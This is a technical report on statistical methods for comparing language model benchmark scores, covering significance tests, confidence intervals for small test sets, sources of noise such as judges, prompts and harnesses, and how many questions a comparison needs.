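Whenever there is a gap between two models' average scores, the bootstrap's standard deviation is smaller than the randomisation test's, so the observed gap looks more unusual. With 50 items and a p-value near 0.015, the bootstrap's standard deviation is about 6% smaller. For a given p-value, this percentage shrinks as the number of items grows.

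In the 8-to-2 example, swapping the outputs of the ten discordant items can produce only even gaps, such as 4, 6 or 8 items. Resampling also produces odd gaps because the number of discordant items varies. The randomisation test is strict here because only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 is significant at the 0.05 level, and equal systems would produce one of those only 2.1% of the time. A lower p-value from the bootstrap therefore does not always mean that the bootstrap is too lenient.

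Smucker and colleagues recommend the randomisation test wherever it applies, because it is simple, the bootstrap has many variants, and organisers choose search topics by hand rather than sampling them at random. Their recommendation seems reasonable for most language model benchmarks too. The bootstrap is still useful for confidence intervals.

### The paired t and z tests

The paired t and z tests divide the average difference between two systems by its standard error:

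SE = √( Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / ( *n*(*n* − 1) ) )

The z test compares the result with a normal distribution, or bell curve. The t test uses a slightly wider curve to allow for error in the estimated spread. At the 0.05 level with 30 items, the ratio must exceed 2.05 for the t test and 1.96 for the z test. With hundreds of items, the two tests give nearly the same result.

Both tests rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages over many independent items are approximately normal even if the individual scores are not. Miller argues that the theorem is enough for any test set with many questions, and that the bootstrap is unnecessary unless the metric or sampling scheme is complicated. The standard error formula also works for fractional scores. Miller points out that in its Llama 3 report, Meta instead applied the simpler formula for right-or-wrong scores to fractional scores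 as well, which tends to overstate the standard error.

Another advantage is that readers can sometimes run a paired test without the item-by-item results. They need each system's standard error and *r*, the correlation between the two systems' scores across items:

SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B )

In Miller's example of Galleon and Dreadnought, each mathematics score has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the correlation is 0.50. The standard error of the 2.5-point difference is therefore also 0.7 points, which gives an interval for the lead of about 1.1 to 3.9 points. Miller's table gives 1.2 to 3.8 because it uses less rounded figures. Few publishers print the correlation, though it would take only one extra column in a table.

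Formula-based tests are less reliable when a few extreme items dominate a small test set. For two of their pairs, Smucker and colleagues report p-values of about 0.07 from the randomisation test and 0.1 from the bootstrap, but 0.17 and 0.22 from the t test.

The formulas also apply only to averages. The guidelines in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, an evaluation tool, give BLEU as an example of a metric for the paired t test. This would mean computing BLEU for each sentence and testing the average, which is a different metric from BLEU on the whole test set. Koehn notes that BLEU doesn't work on single sentences, which often share no four-word sequence with their references.

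### The Wilcoxon and sign tests

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the item-by-item differences by size, ignoring their direction, then compares the total rank of the items where A did better with the total for the items where B did better. The sign test counts only how many items each system won. Both are randomisation tests with a different quantity in place of the average. For right-or-wrong scores, every non-zero difference has the same size, so both tests are equivalent to McNemar's test.

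For graded scores, the Wilcoxon and sign tests can give very different results from a test of averages. In one example from Smucker and colleagues, search system A had a mean score of 0.258 and system B had 0.206. The p-value was 0.014 from the randomisation test, 0.011 from the shifted bootstrap and 0.015 from the t test. The Wilcoxon test gave 0.056 and the sign test gave 0.32, because A did better on only 29 of the 50 topics and its higher mean came from the size of those wins.

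The opposite error is also possible. In the earlier example of equal averages, A scores one point higher than B on 90% of items and nine points lower on the rest. On 100 items with that split, the randomisation and t tests both give p = 1, but the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value below 0.00001 in favour of A.

Smucker and colleagues therefore advise researchers to stop using the Wilcoxon and sign tests for differences between averages. *Spark-LLM-Eval* recommends the Wilcoxon test for scores that are not normally distributed and for ordinal scores, such as a judge's grades from 1 to 5. Smucker and colleagues' advice is better if the published result is an average, because a test should use the same quantity as the claim it supports. The sign test is appropriate when the claim is that A gives the better answer more often, or when judges record only which answer they prefer.

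### Small test sets

On small test sets, normal approximations based on the central limit theorem (CLT) can produce impossible intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives examples from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. Some intervals extended beyond 100%, and others had no width. The table shows the 95% intervals for two possible scores on 20 questions.

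| Method | 20 of 20 right | 19 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 76.2% to 98.8% |

The bootstrap doesn't help with a perfect score, because every resample of 20 right answers also contains 20 right answers. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by moving its centre towards 50%. For a score *s* on *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

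( *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each true score was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every score from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Updating the prior with the test data gives a new distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, the true score has a 95% probability of being in the interval. Many people mistakenly read ordinary confidence intervals this way.

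Bowyer and colleagues simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often each method's intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level even on the smaller sets.

The 92.5% is an average over true scores from 0% to 100%, and the error is concentrated near the ends of that range. For 100 questions, a direct calculation gives 94.3% coverage at a true score of 50% but 87.7% at a true score of 95%. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the scores from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage was generally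 at least as good as the normal approximation's.

For paired comparisons on small test sets, Bowyer and colleagues again found that normal and bootstrap intervals missed the true difference too often. But when the two systems were equally good, the normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The normal approximation therefore seems less harmful for testing whether a difference exists than for estimating its size. The exact McNemar test avoids the approximation, but Bowyer and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

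Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that A is better, which a p-value cannot. In the 8-to-2 example, a simple uniform prior on the share of discordant items that A would win in the long run gives a 96.7% probability that A is better. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.109, which is calculated by assuming that the systems are equal, whereas the prior gives exact equality zero probability. Someone testing minor changes to a prompt, most of which probably do nothing, should be less confident than 96.7%.

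Miller argues for simple formulas, assuming a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues argue against them but agree that the formulas work well with thousands of questions. They decline to name an exact cut-off and recommend the more robust methods at every size, since even the slowest took only a fifth of a second. The choice hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra's score on the 113 DeepSWE tasks, where the Wilson interval, 65.3% to 81.3%, is within one percentage point of the normal interval at both ends. It matters much more with a few dozen items or with scores near 0% or 100%.

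### Which test to use

Analysts should choose the test before seeing any p-values, because trying several tests and reporting the lowest p-value produces extra false positives. The size limits in the table are approximate. If items are related, analysts should swap or resample whole clusters, or use a standard error that allows for clustering.

| Metric | Test set | Test for a difference | Interval for the difference |
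|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | A few hundred items or more | Exact McNemar test | Paired formula |
| Right or wrong | Fewer items, or scores near 0% or 100% | Exact McNemar test | Paired Bayesian interval |
| Average of graded scores | A few hundred items or more | Randomisation or paired t test | Paired formula |
| Average of graded scores | Fewer items | Randomisation test, after checking for extreme differences | Paired t interval, as a rough guide |
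| BLEU, F-score and other metrics that are not averages | About 300 items or more | Randomisation test that recomputes the metric | Paired bootstrap |
| BLEU, F-score and other metrics that are not averages | Fewer items | Randomisation test that recomputes the metric | Paired bootstrap, probably too narrow |
| Which system did better on each item | Any size | Sign test | Wilson interval for A's share of wins |
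| Overall scores only, without item-by-item results | A few hundred items or more | Unpaired z test | Unpaired formula |

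## Measuring the sources of variation in a score

A significance test accounts only for the kinds of chance that the analyst builds into it. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. A tester who runs the benchmark ten times and computes an interval from the spread of the ten totals will get an interval of zero width and conclude that B is certainly better. But A could easily score higher than B on another 100 questions of the same kind, because each model's total would typically vary by about five from one set of questions to another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a similar example to argue that testers must specify which kind of chance they are measuring.

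Some leaderboards make the same mistake. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, bases its error bars on repeated attempts at the same tasks, and that Vals AI also estimates its error from reruns. Terminal-Bench's published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. (Overlap is a strict standard, so some of those models may still differ.)

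### Data noise and prediction noise

Data noise is variation that comes from which items are in the test set. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same item differently each time. To separate them, let *mᵢ* be a model's average score on item *i* over endless attempts, and let *μ* be the average of *mᵢ* over the whole pool of items. The result *s* of a single attempt then differs from *μ* by

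*s* − *μ* = (*mᵢ* − *μ*) + (*s* − *mᵢ*)

The first bracket depends on how hard the item is, and the second on luck in that attempt. The variance is the average of the square of this sum. On any one item the luck averages out to zero, so the product of the two brackets does too, which leaves

Total variance = variance of *mᵢ* across items + average variance of *s* within an item

The first term is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. If a model gets item *i* right with probability *pᵢ*, and the average of these probabilities is *p̄*, the data variance is the average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² and the prediction variance is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). They add up to *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), which is why the usual standard error formula doesn't require estimating them separately.

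The split matters when testers ask each question several times. With *K* answers to each of *n* items,

SE = √( (data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *n* )

The table shows three imaginary models that each have a true score of 50%, tested on 100 questions.

| | Every question is a coin toss | Half always right, half always wrong | Chances spread evenly from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
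| Prediction variance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
| SE with one answer per question | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| SE with four answers | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| SE with unlimited answers | 0 | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

Miller works through the case in the right-hand column, where a second answer to every question removes a third of the variance, four answers per question remove half, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds. Extra answers are hardly worth generating once the prediction variance divided by *K* is much smaller than the data variance.

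The variance of the difference in score between two systems, A and B, has the same two parts. Their prediction variances add because the systems answer independently. The data variance is the variance across items of the difference between A's *mᵢ* and B's *mᵢ*, which is small if the same items are hard for both systems.

Separating data noise from prediction noise requires several answers per item and a correction. With five answers per item, the variance of the item averages still includes some prediction noise, so the analyst should subtract a fifth of the estimated prediction variance to avoid overstating the data noise. Without this correction, Wang's estimates for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Analysts should also estimate prediction noise from item-by-item results rather than from the spread of a few total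 scores, which gives very unstable estimates. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on item-by-item results.

### How large each kind of noise is

Wang calculated the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, and split it into its two parts wherever there were several answers per question. On most benchmarks the total was predictable from one model's score:

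SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

An unpaired comparison of two equally good models has a standard error √2 times as large, so pairing typically cuts the error by about 30%. For Astra and Sol on DeepSWE, the rule gives 4.1 points instead of 5.9, and the p-value for the 1.4-point lead falls from 0.81 to about 0.73. (Both figures assume one answer per task.)

A simple model explains the rule. Suppose both systems have the same probability *u* of getting a given item right, and *u* varies across items according to a Beta(*s*, 1 − *s*) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so most items are either very easy or nearly impossible. Each system's prediction variance on an item is *u*(1 − *u*), which averages *s*(1 − *s*)/2 across items, so the two systems' average variances sum to *s*(1 − *s*).

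Wang found that the rule does not fit multiple-choice tests on which models are close to guessing. It is also inaccurate for pairs of models that agree unusually often or unusually rarely. For a score of 80% on 500 items, it gives a standard error of 1.8 points, while the two invented pairs at the start of this report had paired standard errors of 1.2 and 2.2 points. The rule is useful for judging a published table, but calculating the error directly is better when item-by-item results are available.

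Wang's other main finding is that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make a test much more sensitive. Wang illustrates this with two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant lead |
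|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps most when comparing closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. One run led the other by 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task, and by 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

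Averaging also changes the claim the test supports. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With enough answers to each question, the difference becomes significant, although a user who asks each question once would hardly notice it. A user who asks many times and takes the most common answer would get every question right with either model. Wang's data come only from benchmarks that grade correctness, and the calculations treat every question as independent.

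### Related questions

Like the randomisation test, the standard error needs an adjustment when items are related. Miller uses a correction from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. It is positive when items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, and close to zero when their results are unrelated. If the items in a cluster always have the same result, the cluster counts as a single observation.

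Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models on DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. The last column below shows the number of questions divided by the squared ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
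| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |

The same correction works for a paired comparison if the difference between the two systems' scores on each item replaces the single score. In Miller's invented example, Galleon trails Dreadnought by 2.7 points on MGSM. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent would give a paired standard error of about 1.0 point and a p-value of about 0.008. The clustered standard error is 1.7 points, which raises the p-value to about 0.11.

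### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one, which removes prediction noise, but Miller shows why this doesn't reduce the error. The model in the right-hand column of the earlier table answers true-or-false questions, with chances of success spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always wrong if it was below. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 0.083 to 0.25. The standard error with one answer per question is still 5 points, and extra answers can no longer reduce it.

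Wang observed something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

Changing the temperature can also change the score. If a model's chances of success across questions are spread evenly from 33% to 100%, its average score is 67%, but at temperature zero it gets 75% right. Temperature is part of the system being tested, so testers should use the temperature they want to know about. Where a model gives its answer in its first word or letter, Miller suggests scoring the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which removes prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour.

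### Judges and prompt wording

If a language model grades the answers, the choice of judge adds an error that adding items does not reduce. Suppose judges differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the items contribute a standard error of 4 points on a 100-item test. The combined standard error is √(4² + 3²), or 5 points. With 10,000 items, the items contribute only 0.4 points, but the combined standard error is still 3.0. A confidence interval that ignores differences between judges would then be less than a seventh as wide as it should be.

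Messing adapted methods from survey research and educational testing to measure such errors. For *N* items, *V* wordings of the prompt and *M* judges, a simplified version of the formula is

Var = σ²_item / *N* + σ²_prompt / *V* + σ²_judge / *M* + σ²_item×judge / (*N* × *M*) + …

The item×judge term covers disagreements about particular answers, not a judge's general strictness. Researchers can estimate each term from a small pilot study, then use the formula to predict whether adding items, wordings or judges would reduce the error most.

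One application used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded Messing's work. Four models responded to 36 prompts, and three judges classified the 141 usable responses as safe or unsafe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but its differing effects across judges added 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

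These percentages apply to a single safety score. When two models are compared, a judge who is strict with both affects them equally, so much of the error cancels. The remaining error comes from judges' tendency to favour one model over the other, which Messing's analysis does not estimate. Three judges are also very few for measuring how much judges vary in general. Averaging makes a score more stable but not necessarily more accurate, since all the judges may share a bias.

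Messing found a very different pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. Those figures exclude one wording that caused many answers to be cut off because it didn't ask for a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. The effect of wording therefore depends heavily on which prompts the tester regards as equivalent.

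### Human raters and training runs

People disagree about answers too. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, studied comparisons in which two systems' outputs and the human ratings used as the standard all vary. They simulated 1,000 items with five responses each from system A, system B and the human raters. To imitate two equal systems, they pooled A's and B's responses to each item and drew both systems' responses from the pool. Because the data were simulated, they could draw thousands of new test sets and compare each method's p-value with the true one.

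They found that variation in responses had a large effect on p-values, and that the choice of metric and resampling method mattered most when the systems were similar. The average absolute error per item was a consistently reliable metric. The six resampling methods they compared include redrawing only the responses, only the items, or both, so some omit a source of noise by design. An evaluation that keeps only one rating per item cannot measure disagreement between raters.

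Training adds another source of chance, because two models trained in the same way from different random seeds (starting points) may end up with different abilities. Clark and colleagues made this point about machine translation in 2011 and advised researchers to tune each system several times before claiming an improvement. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. More of these pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark, but fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A significant difference between two trained models therefore shows that those models differ, but researchers need several training runs with each method to claim that one method is better.

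### Harnesses and providers

The harness can affect scores more than chance does on tasks that require a model to use tools. Epoch AI reports in its newsletter post *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that some specialist harnesses have large advantages over general ones, while others have none. The effect is smaller on simpler tests. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a significant difference.

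The company that hosts an open-weight model also affects its score. Epoch AI ran several models through different providers and found that some returned errors, cut answers short or allowed fewer words than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to providers, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers here, so part of the gap between providers reflects reliability rather than answer quality. Such faults bias the score because they can recur on every run, and a significance test would not distinguish this bias from a real difference between models.

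Published scores can still be informative despite these problems. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely.

Whether harness variation belongs in the standard error depends on the claim. A claim about a system treats the harness as a fixed part of that system, but a claim about the model alone has to hold across harnesses. Using 22,198 Terminal-Bench trials of 17 models under six harnesses, Messing estimated that a harness's effect on a particular model, relative to its effect on the others, has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent for two models, they contribute a standard error of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points, to a comparison under one harness. Even with unlimited tasks, a lead would have to be nearly 10 points to be significant as a claim about the models in general.

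### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, defines benchmark accuracy as a model's expected score on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy as its expected score on all similar questions. Prediction noise affects estimates of both, but data noise affects only estimates of generalised accuracy. The usual standard error is therefore correct for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. For the right-hand model in the earlier table, the correct standard error would be 4.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.0 for generalised accuracy.

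Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models for estimating generalised accuracy. In its simplest form, a mixed model assumes that the probability *p* of a correct answer follows

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = the AI model's ability + the item's easiness

and that easiness varies across items according to a normal distribution. Fitting the equation to every model's answers at once uses the results of all of them to estimate how hard each item is. In tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this produced similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

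Mixed models also show where variation comes from. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models gave fairly consistent answers when a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder than others. Questions about logical fallacies varied less in difficulty, but the models' answers to the same question varied more. Sampling more answers to each question would therefore help more on the fallacy task, while adding questions would help more on the table task.

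### Pooling information across benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute has developed a Bayesian version of this approach. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) groups items into subdomains, and subdomains into domains such as coding or reasoning. It uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of the others, and moves it further when the group has little data.

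Suppose a model scores 60% on average across many domains, and true domain scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model then answers 9 of 10 items correctly in a new domain. The standard error of that score is about 15.5 points, so partial pooling gives it a weight of 10² / (10² + 15.5²), or about 0.29. The estimate for the new domain is 60 + 0.29 × 30, or about 69%. If the model had answered 900 of 1,000 items correctly, the estimate would be about 89%.

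Luettgau and colleagues argue that Miller's error bars and t-tests need at least 20 to 30 results per group, which costly agent evaluations may not have. This is a good reason to use their Bayesian model for small samples. Their comparison of GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not show an advantage for large samples, since the model and the t-tests found similar differences on subdomains with 257 to 3,498 items.

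Pooling can also mislead if the prior is too strong. In one of their examples, the prior assumes that performance differs between domains by only a few points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The data outweighed the prior because there were thousands of items, but with 20 items per domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates much closer together.

Their rule, which counts two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, is unreliable. For example, a model with 800 of 1,000 items right has a Bayesian interval of about 77% to 82%, and one with 7 of 10 right has an interval of about 39% to 89%. These models would count as equivalent, even though the second could be 30 points worse.

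*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a rival software package, acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies but uses conventional intervals. For two systems on one benchmark of several hundred items, a clustered paired comparison is simpler than a mixed model and will usually lead to the same conclusion. Mixed models are more useful when an evaluation has many small groups, repeated answers and unequal numbers of items.

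### Are benchmark items a random sample?

Calculating data noise requires assuming that the items are a random sample from a larger pool, but benchmark authors write, collect and filter questions rather than sampling them at random. Miller calls the pool "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". A critic could reasonably object that a standard error based on an imaginary pool has no clear meaning.

One reply is to claim only how accurate a model is on the benchmark itself. Neither this accuracy nor the randomisation test requires a larger pool of questions. This narrower claim is enough for a driving theory test with published questions, which is Wang's example, or for a set of open problems that matter in themselves. But most people who use GPQA Diamond want to know how well a model answers difficult science questions in general, not just the 198 in the benchmark, and that broader claim has to allow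 for the choice of questions.

Another reply is to define the pool as the questions that the same people could have written by the same process. The standard error then has a meaning, but it is best to treat it as a minimum, because it does not cover differences between those questions and the ones a user will ask. In Koehn's translation experiment, scores varied far more between consecutive blocks of text than between mixed samples, which shows how much larger the real variation can be. The objection is therefore a reason to trust a small lead less, but it does not justify leaving out error bars.

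Once models solve some of the tasks on a very small benchmark, luck can decide which of two similar models solves more of them, so the usual statistical standards apply. Some people defend such benchmarks on the grounds that nobody can solve hard tasks by guessing. Wang accepts this argument in extreme cases, since one solution to a famous open problem would be convincing by itself.

A standard error can't show that a benchmark leaves out something important. Messing's example is a toxicity test with no coded hate speech, which could give a very precise score and still miss much of the problem. To find such gaps, evaluators need to compare the items with the real uses or risks the benchmark is supposed to represent.

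## How many questions a comparison needs

GPT-6 Astra's lead of 1.4 points on 113 DeepSWE tasks could easily be due to chance. Before running a benchmark, testers can calculate how large a gap they are likely to detect, or how many items they need to detect a gap that matters to them. They usually aim for a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of the chosen size.

### A formula for right-or-wrong scores

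Let *d* be the share of discordant items and *δ* the true gap between systems A and B. With *n* items, the earlier formula for the paired standard error becomes

SE = √( (*d* − *δ*²) / *n* )

An observed gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps vary around *δ*, and 80% of them are above *δ* − 0.84 SE. For 80% power, *δ* − 0.84 SE must therefore be at least 1.96 SE. Solving for *n* gives

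*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

If 20% of items are discordant, a five-point gap takes 7.84 × (0.2 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 items.

| True gap | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 items | 3,910 | 5,870 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,730 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of items needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula and requires about a third more items. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, the power is only 50%, because half of the observed gaps will be smaller than the true one and so won't be significant.

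The analyst must estimate *d* in advance, usually from a pilot or from earlier models. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that this works well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, where two models' rate of agreement on the practice questions almost perfectly predicted their rate of agreement on the hidden test questions. Without such data, Wang's rule of thumb, SE ≈ √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), gives a rough answer from a score *s* alone. By that rule, detecting a true gap of 1.4 points between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 7,800 tasks with one answer each.

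BLEU and similar metrics have no simple formula for power, so Card and colleagues use simulation. The analyst assumes a true gap, generates thousands of simulated test sets and runs the planned significance test on each. Power is the share of test sets that give a significant result in the right direction. They estimate that a translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

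### More answers or more questions

Miller gives a more general formula, which allows for fractional scores and repeated answers:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K*_A + *σ*_B²/*K*_B) / *δ*²

Here *ω*² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two systems' long-run average scores. The two systems' prediction variances are *σ*_A² and *σ*_B², and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers they give per question. With right-or-wrong scores and one answer per question from each system, the bracket equals *d* − *δ*², so the two formulas agree.

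Suppose each system's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, and the two systems' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Each prediction variance is then 1/6, and *ω*² is 1/12. The table shows the smallest gap that a comparison on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions could detect with 80% power.

| Answers per question from each system | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
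| Detectable gap, in points | 12.8 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.7 |

(Miller makes the same assumptions but uses 1/9 for *ω*², apparently through an arithmetic slip, and so reports 13.2 points for one answer and 7.5 for ten.)

As with a single score, extra answers per question add little once the remaining prediction noise is small compared with *ω*². In this example, detecting a gap below 5.7 points with 80% power would require more questions, no matter how many answers each question had.

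More questions are also the better choice when the total number of answers is fixed. Asking 1,980 questions once each costs about the same to run as asking 198 questions ten times each, since both produce 1,980 answers per system, but it lowers the smallest detectable gap from 6.8 points to 4.1. Repeated answers make more sense when the benchmark is fixed or new questions are expensive to write.

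Miller suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an estimate that detecting a three-point gap takes 969. The corrected variance lowers that estimate to about 730, but this figure assumes no prediction noise. With one answer per question and the prediction noise in the example above, detecting the same gap would take about 3,600 questions. Related questions raise the number further, and Miller provides clustered versions of the three variances to account for this.

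### Benchmarks that are too small

For each of nine test sets, Card and colleagues compared the gap it could detect with the gains researchers typically claimed on it. Eight came from GLUE, then a standard collection of language understanding tests, and the ninth was SQuAD 2.0.

| Test set | Items | Detectable gap, in points | Average claimed gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
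| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The three smallest test sets could not reliably detect a typical gain. Card and colleagues expected the problem to get worse, because the average gains included easy wins over weak early models. They estimated that only 46% of past comparisons had adequate statistical power, and suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. Studies with human raters were often too small as well. In 69% of the human-rating comparisons they collected from a 2019 conference, raters judged 100 items or fewer.

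Many current benchmarks are far smaller because they test agents on long tasks that are expensive to run. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) analysed 262 runs on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. They first calculated the smallest gap that could be significant in the best case. The exact McNemar test requires a split of at least 6 to 0, so this gap is 6/*n*. They then used simulations based on the agents' actual disagreements to estimate the gap each benchmark could detect with 80% power.

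| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap that can be significant | Gap detectable with 80% power | Pairs of runs not significantly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 58.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 36.9% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 68.1% |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 97.7% |
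| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 31.1% |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 21.0% |

The best and worst runs on AssistantBench were 15.2 points apart, so no difference between runs could have been significant. For DeepSWE's 113 tasks, with one attempt per task, the smallest detectable gap is 5.3 points in the best case. The calculations treat tasks as independent, but some tasks involve the same code repository, so the true detectable gaps may be larger.

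Large question-and-answer benchmarks can separate closer scores. Chandrahas compared nine older models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Between neighbors in the ranking, gaps of 1.5 points or more were significant, but gaps of 0.8 to 1.3 points were not. The analysis corrected for 36 comparisons, but it could not pair the models' results question by question because only total scores were available.

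Models are especially hard to compare on rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models that give harmful answers to 1% and 0.5% of prompts. Eight published safety test sets had between 14.9% and 59.3% power to detect this difference, apparently with a one-sided test. A two-sided test with 80% power would need about 4,670 prompts per model.

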